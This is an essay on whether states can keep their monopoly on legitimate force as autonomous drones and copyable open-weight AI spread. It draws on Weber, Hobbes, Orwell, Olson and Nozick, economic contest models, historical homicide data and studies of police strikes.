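# Whether states can keep their monopoly on violence when robots and AI are widely available

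## What the monopoly on violence is, and what machines could change

A state has a monopoly on violence when it successfully claims that only it, and those it permits, may rightfully use force in its territory. Nearly every modern government makes this claim. Its police may break down a door and its prisons may hold a person for years, but anyone who does the same without permission commits a crime. The usual defence, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, is that one holder of force costs less and leaves fewer people dead than many armed rivals would. Robots that can carry weapons, and AI software that anyone can copy, could change who is able to use force and how many people it takes. Writers disagree about whether the monopoly will survive these machines, and even about whether they will strengthen or weaken it.

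### Weber's definition

The phrase "monopoly on violence" comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich, Weber (1919) defined the state as the community that successfully "claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a ...". He defined it by its means rather than its purposes because political bodies have taken on almost every task at one time or another, and no task has always belonged to them alone.

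In Weber's definition, a state "claims" the monopoly. The monopoly is therefore primarily a claim about who has the right to use violence, and a state can keep making it while plenty of unlawful violence takes place. The claim must also succeed. A government in exile makes the same claim as the government that expelled it, but nobody at home acts on the exiled government's claim. Success is a matter of degree, and Weber did not specify how much a state needs to remain a state.

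People misunderstand "legitimate" more than any other word in Weber's definition. He explained it as "considered to be legitimate", so a ruler's use of force is legitimate in this sense if the governed believe it is rightful, and even a cruel government can have legitimacy. He named three grounds for this belief: long custom, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and trust in legal rules. He added that fear and hope are also major reasons people obey.

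"Territory" limits the claim to the area within the state's borders. It also distinguishes the modern state from older arrangements. Weber noted that in the past all sorts of institutions, beginning with the kin group, routinely used force. The state's monopoly therefore had a beginning, and the definition does not guarantee that it will last.

Weber's definition does not require everyone else to be unarmed. Others may use force as far as the state permits it, and the state counts as the only source of the right. A farmer with a licensed shotgun, a guard on an armoured van and a householder who hits a burglar and pleads self-defence all fit within the monopoly, because they act under rules that the state wrote and can rewrite. By the usual estimates, American civilians own more guns than there are Americans, and the United States is still a state in Weber's sense. A shop that sold drones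 to anyone would not end the monopoly as long as the state could still enforce its rules on the use of force.

### Capacity, licence and command

The monopoly on violence has three parts: capacity (who is able to use force), licence (who has permission to use it) and command (who gives the orders). A state can hold some of these without the others.

For an afternoon in October 2019, the Mexican state lost the capacity to enforce its will in the city of Culiacán. Soldiers detained Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the drug trafficker known as El Chapo. Sinaloa cartel gunmen then filled the streets, where they had more guns than the soldiers, and the government ordered his release. The soldiers still obeyed the government, and few Mexicans thought the cartel had any right to do what it did.

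In parts of Northern Ireland in the 1970s, the state lacked only licence, because its decisions about who could use force no longer carried authority there. After the British Army cleared the barricades from the republican districts of Derry and Belfast in July 1972, it could send a patrol down any street, and it took its orders from London throughout. Yet many residents of those districts would not call the police. The Provisional IRA, an illegal armed group, punished thieves instead, often by shooting them in the legs.

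Weber's lecture includes an example of command changing hands, the German revolution of 1918. New leaders gained control of the officials and the material apparatus by election or usurpation, and based their right to rule on the will of the governed. The apparatus itself stayed in place. The same happens in a successful coup, where the police keep working but answer to new leaders.

### How weapons shape political order

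According to Weber, any ruler who governs through an organisation needs an obedient staff and the material goods that violence requires. He explained the rise of the modern state largely by who owned these goods. A feudal vassal supplied his own equipment for war, so his lord had to share power with him. Princes gradually took the goods out of private hands, until no official owned the money he paid out or the war machines he controlled. The staff obeyed partly out of belief and partly for pay and honour, and Weber thought the fear of losing that pay and honour ultimately tied them to the ruler.

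A new weapon can affect a state's monopoly on violence by changing what effective arms cost or how many willing people a ruler or a rebel must find to use them.

George Orwell made the classic statement about the cost of weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945, some ten weeks after Hiroshima. He complained that the newspapers had printed diagrams of protons but skipped the urgent question of how hard the bomb was to make. He proposed the rule that costly and complicated weapons promote despotism, because only the strong can have them, while a cheap and simple weapon "gives claws to the weak".

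Orwell's best example was the musket, which worked fairly well and which workshops almost anywhere could make. He credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was harder to make, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could move it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans were able to put up a fight. He thought every later advance favoured the state over the individual. He counted five countries able to wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945, and he expected the atomic bomb to reduce the number further. If the bomb had turned out as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought the result might have been barbarism, or it might have been the end of national sovereignty and of the centralised police state.

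He also allowed for exceptions, and some large ones followed in the next decades. France had tanks, bombers and, from February 1960, an atomic bomb, which it first tested in the Algerian desert. It still left Algeria in 1962, after a long war against a movement that had none of these weapons. The rule is also conditional, since a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A cheap attack changes little if the defence is cheaper still. The cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it is called the offence-defence balance.

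The second route is the state's need for soldiers. In 1793 revolutionary France declared a levy of the whole nation, and by the First World War the European powers were mobilizing tens of millions of men. A ruler who needs that many soldiers has to take some account of what they want. Suffrage campaigners in Sweden used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and its parliament agreed to a broad male franchise in 1909. Britain extended the vote to almost all adult men in 1918 and let those who had served in the war vote from the age of nineteen. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while conscripts were fighting in Vietnam.

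The link between armies and rights is looser than the Swedish slogan implies. Prussia conscripted its men from 1814, yet from 1849 until 1918 it elected its parliament under a system that weighted each man's vote by the taxes he paid. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although it did not expect them to fight. Mass service probably strengthened the demand for rights, but that demand had other sources too.

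The more direct effect of needing many people to carry out force is that they can refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, officers sent soldiers against crowds, but the soldiers joined the crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. The German revolution that Weber described began when sailors refused to put to sea. The soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's force are the ruler's enforcers, and their possible refusal limits what the ruler can command, even without a constitutional rule.

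Cheap weapons make outsiders more capable of violence, while weapons that need few people to operate them reduce the power that enforcers have over their commanders. One machine could do both, since a drone that finds its own target is useful to a rebel leader with ten recruits and also to a general whose conscripts might not fire. It is not obvious in advance which effect is larger, and this is a large part of why people make opposite predictions about the same technology.

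### Copied software and built machines

"Widely available" means different things for software and for robots. Copyable AI is trained software that its holder can duplicate and run many times, paying only for the hardware and power. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an open-weight model and alter it, including by training away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hardware limits who can run the largest models, which need a server full of specialised chips, but it is much less of a limit for a program that only has to recognise a fuel tank from the air.

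Each robot, on the other hand, has to be built from motors, batteries, sensors and chips. It wears out, takes up space in a lorry, and can be seized by the police. Customs officers can count robots at a port but have no comparable way to count downloads. The availability of robots depends on unit price, factory output and spare parts. But a robot's skill is software, so an engineer who gets one drone to steer without a radio link has, in effect, done it for every drone that can run the program.

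### Where both stood in late 2026

At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed models, which people can use but whose parameters the developer keeps. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched each open model's score on a common index. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities, where software comes closest to being a weapon on its own. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best open model matches the best closed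 models of six to seven months earlier.

The general figures probably understate how far open models lag behind. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may overstate it, since a careless hosting company can make an open model look worse than it is. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, many of them open-weight, as the United States tightens its rules on rented chips and American firms get better at stopping rivals from training on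 their models' output.

Even doubled, the lag is around a year or less. If the pattern holds, anyone with the servers will before long be able to do what a handful of firms can do today. An armed group cares mainly whether a model is good enough for the particular job it has in mind. The distance to the frontier matters more to a defender who hopes to stay ahead.

Some machines have already killed people with no operator steering them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the station. It flew with no link to a human, failed to clear a building and exploded near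 people who were sheltering. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is fair about the flight but less fair about the choice of target, since people had decided beforehand what the drone should hit.

An earlier case fits the definition better, but the evidence for it is weaker. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relies on a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who described a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the test involved ten drones and killed at least two combatants. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies the account with "if confirmed", which seems right for a claim from inside the industry. In both cases the user was a state at war.

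The Russian drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer module made by Nvidia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The module is not on sale in Russia, but Ruberry reports that it gets there through resale markets. Orwell's rule depends on how hard a weapon is to make, so it gives no clear answer for a part like this chip, which very few countries could make but a great many people can buy.

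Small attack drones without such a module cost a few hundred dollars each, and Ukrainian factories made more than a million in 2024. Walking robots are much further from use as enforcers, though their prices have dropped. In July 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree offered its R1 humanoid from $5,900, but at that price it is a machine for research and demonstrations. Police work requires more than attack does, because an officer has to search a flat, tell a suspect from a bystander and hold someone without injuring them. States still rely on people for these tasks.

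People hold four competing views about where this leads. The first is that cheap machines will break the monopoly by arming everyone else. The second is that they will strengthen it, because states can field more of them. The third is that the monopoly will survive but pass to firms or to a small group. The fourth is that no single party should control force, and that machines could make the monopoly unnecessary. People who hold these views disagree about whether cheap drones favour armed groups or states, whether anyone can control access to the software and the machines, and whether rulers still need people to obey them.

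## Why one holder of force may be cheaper and less violent than many

The case for the monopoly begins with what people would do if nobody held one. In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English civil wars, Hobbes observed that the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plan or by joining with others who face the same danger, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. He named three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. People attack for gain when they want the same thing, for safety when they distrust each other, and for reputation when someone slights them.

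Distrust matters most in this argument because it can start a fight between people who are neither greedy nor vain. Suppose a farmer is content with his own field, but some of his neighbours may want more and he can't tell which. If whoever strikes first will probably win, his safest course is to subdue the neighbours before they can threaten him. They can reason the same way, so they have grounds to fear even the contented farmer. People who would be happy with what they have must also expand to keep up with the few who enjoy conquest, because anyone who only defended himself would eventually face a much larger enemy.

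War in this sense can go on without any fighting. Hobbes compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. As long as everyone knows the others are ready to fight, nobody can count on keeping a harvest or a building, so few people plant or build. Promises don't help much, because a person who disarms while others stay armed becomes their prey. If attackers can expect punishment from a common power that everyone fears, the farmer no longer has to attack first.

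Hobbes admitted that this condition had probably never existed everywhere at once. For evidence of it, he pointed to civil wars and to ordinary habits, such as people locking their chests against their own servants even when they have laws and armed officers to protect them. The locks are good evidence of distrust but weak evidence that people would attack their neighbours pre-emptively if the officers went away.

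### How a single protector could arise

Hobbes thought people could leave this condition by agreeing to give up their right to use force. Two twentieth-century writers explained how a single protector could arise without such an agreement.

The American economist Mancur Olson compared roving bandits with bandits who settle in one place. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps other robbers out can rob the same people every year, so he wants them to have something worth taking next year. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, an early twentieth-century Chinese warlord who taxed the people in his territory heavily but suppressed the roving gangs. Apparently most people there preferred him to the gangs.

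The settled bandit has a real but partial interest in his subjects' output. If he takes a third of it, he gets a third of any increase, so he will hire another guard only if doing so raises output by at least three times the guard's wage. The subjects, spending their own money, would hire any guard who added more than his wage. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) explains that a single force can protect everybody with fewer people than it would take for each household to guard itself. More people can then do useful work, and fewer turn to robbery.

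In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a market in which people hire firms to protect them and settle their disputes. He considered what happens when clients of two firms quarrel and the firms disagree about who is right. If the firms fight and one of them usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each firm wins near its own base, clients move or switch until each firm has its own territory. If the firms are evenly matched, fighting becomes so expensive that they agree to accept the rulings of a common judge. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes.

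Nozick then argued that this dominant agency may stop the remaining independents from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, provided it compensates the independents, which it can do most cheaply by protecting them too. The agency then decides who may use force in the territory and protects everyone there, which makes it a minimal state, even though nobody intended to create one.

His argument relies on the fact that a weaker protection firm may lose a fight its client needs it to win, whereas a car that isn't the best still gets its owner to work. Clients therefore have a strong reason to leave the weaker firm, but only if strength reliably decides fights. The case of evenly matched firms is also less conclusive than the other two, because firms that share a judge could keep separate guards. People who favour competing protectors think this arrangement could last.

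### Force that people can avoid

A monopoly can also make violence easier to avoid. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay calling for an international law to stop the development of superhuman AI, makes this argument about states in general. In a well-run state, force comes from only a few sources, such as the country, the county and the city, so an ordinary person can learn their rules and avoid violence by following them. For example, someone who pays her taxes can expect that nobody will shoot her over them.

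Avoiding violence by following the rules is much harder when there are several armed groups. If a shopkeeper pays one gang, a second may punish him for it, and nothing he does will satisfy both. The essay's claim is modest, since predictable laws may still be terrible. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest is a victim of injustice, but he is better off than one who hands it over and may be killed anyway.

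Force can be unpredictable even when it has a single source. In 1937 Stalin's government gave its regional police quotas of people to arrest, so obedience was little protection. Predictability also doesn't require a strict monopoly, because people can learn the rules of three or four authorities if those authorities respect each other's limits. The argument therefore supports having a small number of known sources of force with public rules. Cheap anonymous machines could undermine that even where the state remained by far the strongest party, because people who don't know who sent a drone can't work out which rule to follow to avoid the next one.

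### What arming costs in a simple model

Economists have turned Hobbes's argument into a model that is simple enough to work by hand. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, review several forms of it. In the form that fits best here, there are N equal groups, each with resources R. Group i spends G<sub>i</sub> on arms and uses the rest to produce goods. No law protects anyone's goods, so the groups divide the total output according to their arms, and group i gets the share

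$$p_i = \frac{G_i^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m + \dots + G_N^m}$$

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in arms turns into an advantage in winnings. If one group has twice the arms of the other, it gets 59% of the output when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1, and 80% when m is 2. These shares can also represent each group's chance of winning everything, as long as the groups are indifferent to risk.

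The groups arm because each can gain by outspending the other. Suppose each has 100 units and m is 1. If each spends 10 on arms, they produce 180 between them and get 90 each. If one group then raises its spending to 20, output falls to 170, but that group's share rises to two thirds, so it gets about 113. The other group then has a strong reason to spend more too. The escalation ends when both spend 50 and get 50 each, because a group that moved to 40 or 60 would get only about 49. Both would be much better off spending 10 or nothing, but neither can trust the other to keep its spending that low.

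The general result comes from comparing a gain with a cost. When a group moves one more unit of resources into arms, total output falls by one unit, but the group bears only its own share of that loss, which is 1/N when the groups are equal. Its share of the output meanwhile rises by m(N−1)/(N²G), and the output it shares in is N(R−G). In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

$$\frac{G}{R} = \frac{m(N-1)}{1+m(N-1)}$$

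| Number of groups | Decisiveness (m) | Resources that go to arms | What each group keeps out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0% | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 67% | 33 |

In the model, waste rises with the number of groups because each group bears a smaller share of the damage it does to total output. A single group spends nothing on arms, but only because the model leaves out the costs of running a monopoly, such as police, courts, prisons and enough soldiers to deter new rivals.

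Real states spend far less than half their resources on force. World military spending was about 2.3% of world output in 2023, according to Skaperdas and Vaidya. Few countries spend less than 1%, and Saudi Arabia spends around 7%. Police cost rich countries roughly another 1%. On these figures, a typical state spends 3% or 4% of output to keep its monopoly and defend its borders, while the five armed groups in the model spend 67% or 80%.

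This comparison makes the monopoly look better than it should. States keep armies largely because of other states, and no common power stands above them, so military spending is itself a cost of anarchy. If the world consisted of two equal blocs and m were 1, the formula would have them spend half of everything on arms. It gives 2.3% only if m is about 0.024, and then a bloc that doubled its arms would raise its share from 50% to just 50.4%, which is implausibly small. The model evidently omits something that holds down arms spending between states, and the same thing might hold it down between armed groups inside a country. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also knew of no empirical estimates of functions like this one, so setting m at 1 is a convention.

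Places where the monopoly has partly failed are a better guide to the cost, and Skaperdas and Vaidya collect estimates of it. In one study of 115 conflicts, countries in civil war lost about 20% of output compared with similar countries at peace. In the decades after mafia activity intensified in Apulia and Basilicata, in southern Italy, output per person was 16% lower than in a statistical comparison region. The estimated loss from terrorism in the Basque Country is about 10%. These losses include destruction and missing investment as well as spending on weapons, and Italy and Spain still had working states throughout. The estimates suggest that contested force costs several times what states normally spend on force, but far less than 80% of output.

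### Bargains and repeated dealings

The model mainly omits that armed parties can negotiate. War destroys things and its outcome is uncertain, so both sides usually do better if they divide the goods without fighting. But *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) shows that if the parties expect to divide the goods in proportion to their strength, they may arm more heavily than they would for a war, because peace leaves more to divide and arms still determine who gets it.

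How much two rivals spend on arms depends on how much of their income the law protects and how they divide the rest. Skaperdas and Vaidya model two parties who contest part of their combined income. Law protects a fraction σ of it, and the parties split the rest by a rule that gives arms a weight of β, where 1 means that strength decides everything and 0 means an equal split. Together they spend β(1−σ)/2 of total income on arms. With no legal protection and full weight on strength, they spend half. If law protects half of the income and arms have half the weight, the same selfish parties spend an eighth.

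In this model, the destructiveness of war keeps the parties to an unarmed bargain. If fighting would destroy at least half of the contested income, they can sustain an equal split with no arms at all. If fighting would leave 80% intact, arms need a weight of at least 0.2, because otherwise one party would gain by secretly arming and seizing all of the income. A drone that kills a rival leader and leaves his warehouse standing makes conflict less destructive, so in this model it also makes peaceful bargains harder to keep without arms.

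Parties that deal with each other repeatedly have more to lose from a fight. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by arming less, but only down to a "war constraint", below which cooperation would no longer prevent an attack. Repeated dealing is probably a large part of why the world's states spend only 2.3% of GDP on their militaries.

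Caring about the future can also cause war, though, as Skaperdas shows with a simple example. Two parties divide 100 units in each of two periods, and each must spend 20 on arms per period. If they settle, each ends up with 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, the war destroys 20 units and each can expect only 20 for that period. But the winner eliminates the loser and keeps all 100 units in the second period, without having to arm. Each side has an even chance of winning, so the second period is worth 50 to it after a war and 30 after a settlement. War is the better choice for anyone who values the second period at more than half as much as the first. In this example, rivals fight to gain the savings from a monopoly, so larger savings give them more reason to fight over who will hold it.

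### When anarchy lasts, and what automation might do to it

Some groups of armed rivals last a long time and others collapse. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, and he argued that such a system can be orderly. His opening examples in the later book version (Hirshleifer, 2009) include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners fighting off claim jumpers, and male elephant seals.

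He found that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to survive. If decisiveness is high, a party with a small lead wins a large share of the resources, which it can use to extend its lead until it dominates. In the table above, five groups at m = 1 keep 20 units each, so if survival takes 25, some of them will disappear. At m = 0.5 they keep 33 each, and all five can survive.

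When anarchy breaks down, it can turn into a hierarchy or into what Hirshleifer called amorphy, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves around too much to be worth guarding. For people, it would mean living by grabbing resources and moving on. So there is no guarantee that a failed state will split into stable small ones, or that a good government will follow when anarchy breaks down.

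In the contest model, cheaper weapons don't reduce spending on arms under anarchy. Each group's share depends only on the ratio of its arms to the others', so if the price of arms halves for everybody, each group buys twice as many and spends the same. Cheap weapons matter more because they can increase the number of groups. Few leaders can raise a force that needs thousands of recruits, but many more can raise one that needs a dozen people and a workshop. At m = 1, going from two groups to five raises spending on arms from 50% to 80%. A fall in decisiveness (m) could cancel out this increase, since five groups at m = 0.25 also spend 50%.

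Much depends on whether automation makes fighting more or less decisive, and both are plausible. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a result in which a parameter, m, is higher when luck matters less in a contest. Machines don't panic or desert, which removes some of the luck. An army can also install a better targeting program on every drone in its fleet overnight, so higher spending could lead to victory more reliably. The large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War are a partial precedent. Skaperdas treats them as more decisive than medieval feudal levies, with consequences for the size of political units.

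But machines that run the same software share its flaws. If one jamming technique or hidden bug can disable a whole fleet, the bigger fleet may lose because of a single discovery, so luck matters again. Extra machines are also of limited use against an enemy who hides. A government with a hundred times as many drones as a gang gains little from most of them if it can't find the gang. These effects lower decisiveness. If automation made groups richer, it would also help anarchy last by keeping more of them above the survival minimum.

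When a gang obtains the same software as an army, the army's advantage shrinks, but an advantage of any given size may still help just as much in a fight. A defender's advantage is a separate effect, because it helps one side even when both are equally armed. Without measurements of these effects, we can't use the model to predict whether robots favour a single winner or many surviving armed groups. Even if they favour a single winner, it may not be the existing state.

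### The protector as predator

A party strong enough to stop everyone else from robbing people is also strong enough to rob them. John Locke used this argument against absolute monarchy in 1689, saying that people would be foolish to guard against polecats and foxes and then think themselves safe with a lion. Even Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to resist an attack on his life, but a subject who resists the sovereign has little chance of winning.

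The contest doesn't favour a decent winner either. In Skaperdas's two-party model, the less productive side gives up less output by arming, so it arms more heavily and is more likely to win. He mentions the Central Asian tribal federations that conquered richer settled states, but warns that the pattern doesn't always hold.

In a 1985 essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist Charles Tilly compared governments to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. He argued that governments often do the same when they exaggerate foreign threats or provoke wars and then collect taxes to fight them. European rulers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries built tax offices and courts largely to pay for fighting their rivals, and order at home was partly a by-product.

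Tilly's comparison makes the monopoly look worse than Olson's story does, because Tilly's ruler may sell protection from himself, while Olson's bandit protects his subjects from robbers who would exist anyway. Real states do some of each. Monopolies at home can also enlarge the conflicts between rulers. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that traditional hierarchies reduced conflict inside their borders but moved it up to a more organised level. Hobbes had noticed this too, and described kings as gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. He thought it tolerable because their subjects could keep working, but the bombing of cities in later wars weakens that argument.

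Olson would reply that a secure ruler has good reason to leave his subjects prosperous. Skaperdas and Vaidya give three reasons to doubt this. First, the profits of ruling attract challengers, so rulers seldom feel secure and tend to take what they can while they hold power. Second, prosperity can threaten the ruler, since merchants ask for a share of power and rebels can use the roads. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, reportedly told Rwanda's president that he had built no roads in thirty years of rule, and that Rwanda's roads were now bringing the rebels to its capital. Third, a ruler can't make promises on behalf of his successor. One review of the evidence found that the twentieth-century dictators who hoped to found dynasties, and so should have cared most about the future, were the most predatory.

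The better reply to Tilly is that a state can hold a monopoly on force without giving any one person full command of it. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that modern states limit predation through law, checks and balances, and offices that outlast the people who fill them. A lender who offers a thirty-year mortgage has to believe that the land register, the courts and the basic law will work in much the same way through several changes of government. Few lenders would believe that of a king who could cancel the debt. The existence of large markets for such mortgages is decent evidence that many governments are bound by their own rules.

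These limits make the monopoly much easier to defend, but the defence now covers states whose parliaments control the money, whose courts can rule against the government, and whose officers obey those rulings. It gives little support to a monopoly in general. Because courts have no troops of their own, the reply to Tilly assumes that enough of the state's enforcers would obey a court's judgment over the ruler's order.

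## Whether states have in fact reduced violence

European court records provide the longest-running evidence of how violence changes as states grow stronger. In 1278 a panel of royal justices in London reviewed every homicide in the twenty-five years since its last visit, and its clerks listed 145. London had perhaps 40,000 people, so the rate was about 15 homicides a year per 100,000, roughly ten times the twentieth-century average for western Europe. Most of the killings began as quarrels, often after drinking.

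*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines about 390 local estimates of this kind, from more than ninety publications, with national statistics. Its European average is 32 per 100,000 for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and 41 for the fifteenth. The average then falls to 19, 11 and 3.2 in the next three centuries, and to 1.4 in the twentieth. The fall started in the north-west and reached Italy last.

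| Homicides a year per 100,000 | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 23 | 47 | no data | 56* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12* |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

*Fewer than five estimates.

The critique *Hard numbers* points out that anyone who uses these rates has to assume authorities punished and recorded killings fairly consistently long before they compiled crime statistics. They often didn't. In early modern Amsterdam, perhaps as few as one killing in ten led to a suspect in court. But courts missed more killings in the earlier centuries than in the later ones, so this error understates the fall. Better medicine exaggerates the fall in violence, because many people who once died of infected wounds would now survive. But doctors could do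 little about such wounds before the late nineteenth century, and most of the fall had happened by then. Only a very large error could produce a drop of this size, so the fall is probably real.

The cause of the decline is much less certain. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people learned to restrain themselves as the state took over the use of force and as trade made them depend on more strangers. His theory fits the figures well, but Eisner warns that most theories of the decline were devised after the fact. Other scholars credit Protestantism or modern individualism. The Violence Research Centre at Cambridge, which hosts Eisner's project, still describes the causes as controversial.

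The timing doesn't entirely fit a simple version of Elias's theory. The Dutch Republic was a loose federation of provinces, yet killing fell there earlier than in most of Europe. England's homicide rate was already down to about 2 per 100,000 before London got a professional police force in 1829, so police patrols can't explain the English decline. It might be explained by courts that punished killers and lords who no longer kept private armies. A state's formal claim to the monopoly was also not enough by itself. In the early 1880s, the districts of Milan and Palermo were under the same Italian government, but Milan had 3.6 homicides per 100,000 and Palermo had 45.1.

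### Societies without states

Medieval Europe had kings and courts, so its homicide rates can't show what happens without a state. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley (*War Before Civilization*, 1996) and the psychologist Steven Pinker (*The Better Angels of Our Nature*, 2011) estimated violence in stateless societies from excavated skeletons and anthropologists' records. At Pinker's 21 archaeological sites, violence caused an average of about 15% of deaths. In his 27 stateless societies with usable records, war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year. He put the figure for the world in the twentieth century at about 60, including genocides.

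Critics mainly object to how these samples were selected. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson examined the 21 sites and argued that they were unusually violent and not representative of other sites. One is Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers massacred a village of several hundred people in the fourteenth century. Archaeologists know a lot about Crow Creek because of the massacre. They would have much less to write about a village whose people died of fever, so such a village is less likely to end up in a sample.

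The records of living societies have other problems. Many of the violent deaths among the Aché, a foraging people in Paraguay, were killings by Paraguayan frontiersmen, so they are poor evidence of violence among the Aché themselves. Rates in small populations are also unstable. In a band of 30 people, one killing puts that year's rate at over 3,000 per 100,000. Violence also varies greatly between societies. When Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg counted lethal attacks in 21 societies of mobile foragers, nearly half of the 148 cases came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

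At the lower end, the anthropologist Richard Lee's count of killings among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari implies about 29 a year per 100,000 people, which is still about twenty times the modern European rate and close to the medieval one. So stateless life can certainly be much more dangerous than life in modern Denmark, but the average of 524 is weak evidence because it depends so heavily on the choice of cases.

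Changes within a single society are more informative, because culture and terrain stay mostly the same. In the New Guinea highlands, fighting between clans dropped quickly in many places after Australian patrol officers banned it, although there were very few officers. It returned in several areas in the 1970s, as colonial control weakened. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if many clans had been fighting out of fear and welcomed an excuse to stop. But the patrols also shot people, and nobody kept good counts of the violence before they arrived.

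### When the police stop work

Police strikes are a better test, because enforcement can disappear overnight while everything else about a place stays the same. Brazil's Military Police are the ordinary state police who patrol the streets. The constitution forbids them to strike, so in February 2017 relatives of officers in Espírito Santo state demonstrated outside the barracks and the officers stayed inside. The strike lasted three weeks, and 215 people died in the violence. The state had been averaging about three homicides a day, so this was roughly three times the normal toll, even though the federal government sent about 3,000 soldiers.

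A rise in homicides during a single strike could be due to a gang war that would have happened anyway. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) therefore pools 29 Military Police strikes between 2000 and 2019 and compares daily homicides in the affected states with those in other states. Homicides during the strikes were 45% above average, mostly because of shootings in public places. Homicides had not been rising before the strikes, and deaths in car accidents didn't increase during them. The effect disappeared when Mancha reran the analysis as if each strike had started a month earlier.

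Mancha then looked at who died when police went on strike in 2020 in Ceará, whose capital, Fortaleza, was divided between two criminal groups. In the districts the groups disputed, suspected gang members made up about 70% of the additional homicide victims. Mancha's explanation is close to Hobbes's account of distrust. With fewer police about, each gang risks less and stands to gain more by attacking, and neither can credibly promise to hold back, so both fight.

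*What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) studies the same strike by forecasting how many homicides would have occurred without it. Aziani estimates that police presence fell by about half and that homicides rose by 110% to 250%. The range is wide partly because the strike lasted less than two weeks. The estimate of police presence relies on police associations' claim that 65% of officers took part.

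Gradual changes in police numbers seem to have smaller effects. These are hard to measure because cities hire officers when crime goes up, which can make police look like a cause of crime. Official counts of officers also contain errors, which Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary corrected in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018) by comparing two separate counts for the same cities. They found that 10% more police went with about 7% fewer murders. In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (2022), Chalfin and other colleagues estimated from data on 242 American cities that every 10 to 17 officers hired prevent one homicide a year. Per head, the benefit was about twice as large for Black people as for white people. The extra officers also made many more arrests for minor offences, and these fell disproportionately on Black people.

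Other evidence that states reduce violence is weaker. Aziani's review covers research on American police who cut back on stops and arrests after 2014. Several of the studies link the cutbacks to more killings, and several find no effect. The evidence on spending is weaker still. *Public Safety and Intentional Homicides* found that public security budgets made no relevant difference to homicides in Espírito Santo from 1980 to 2022, while inequality and access to firearms increased them.

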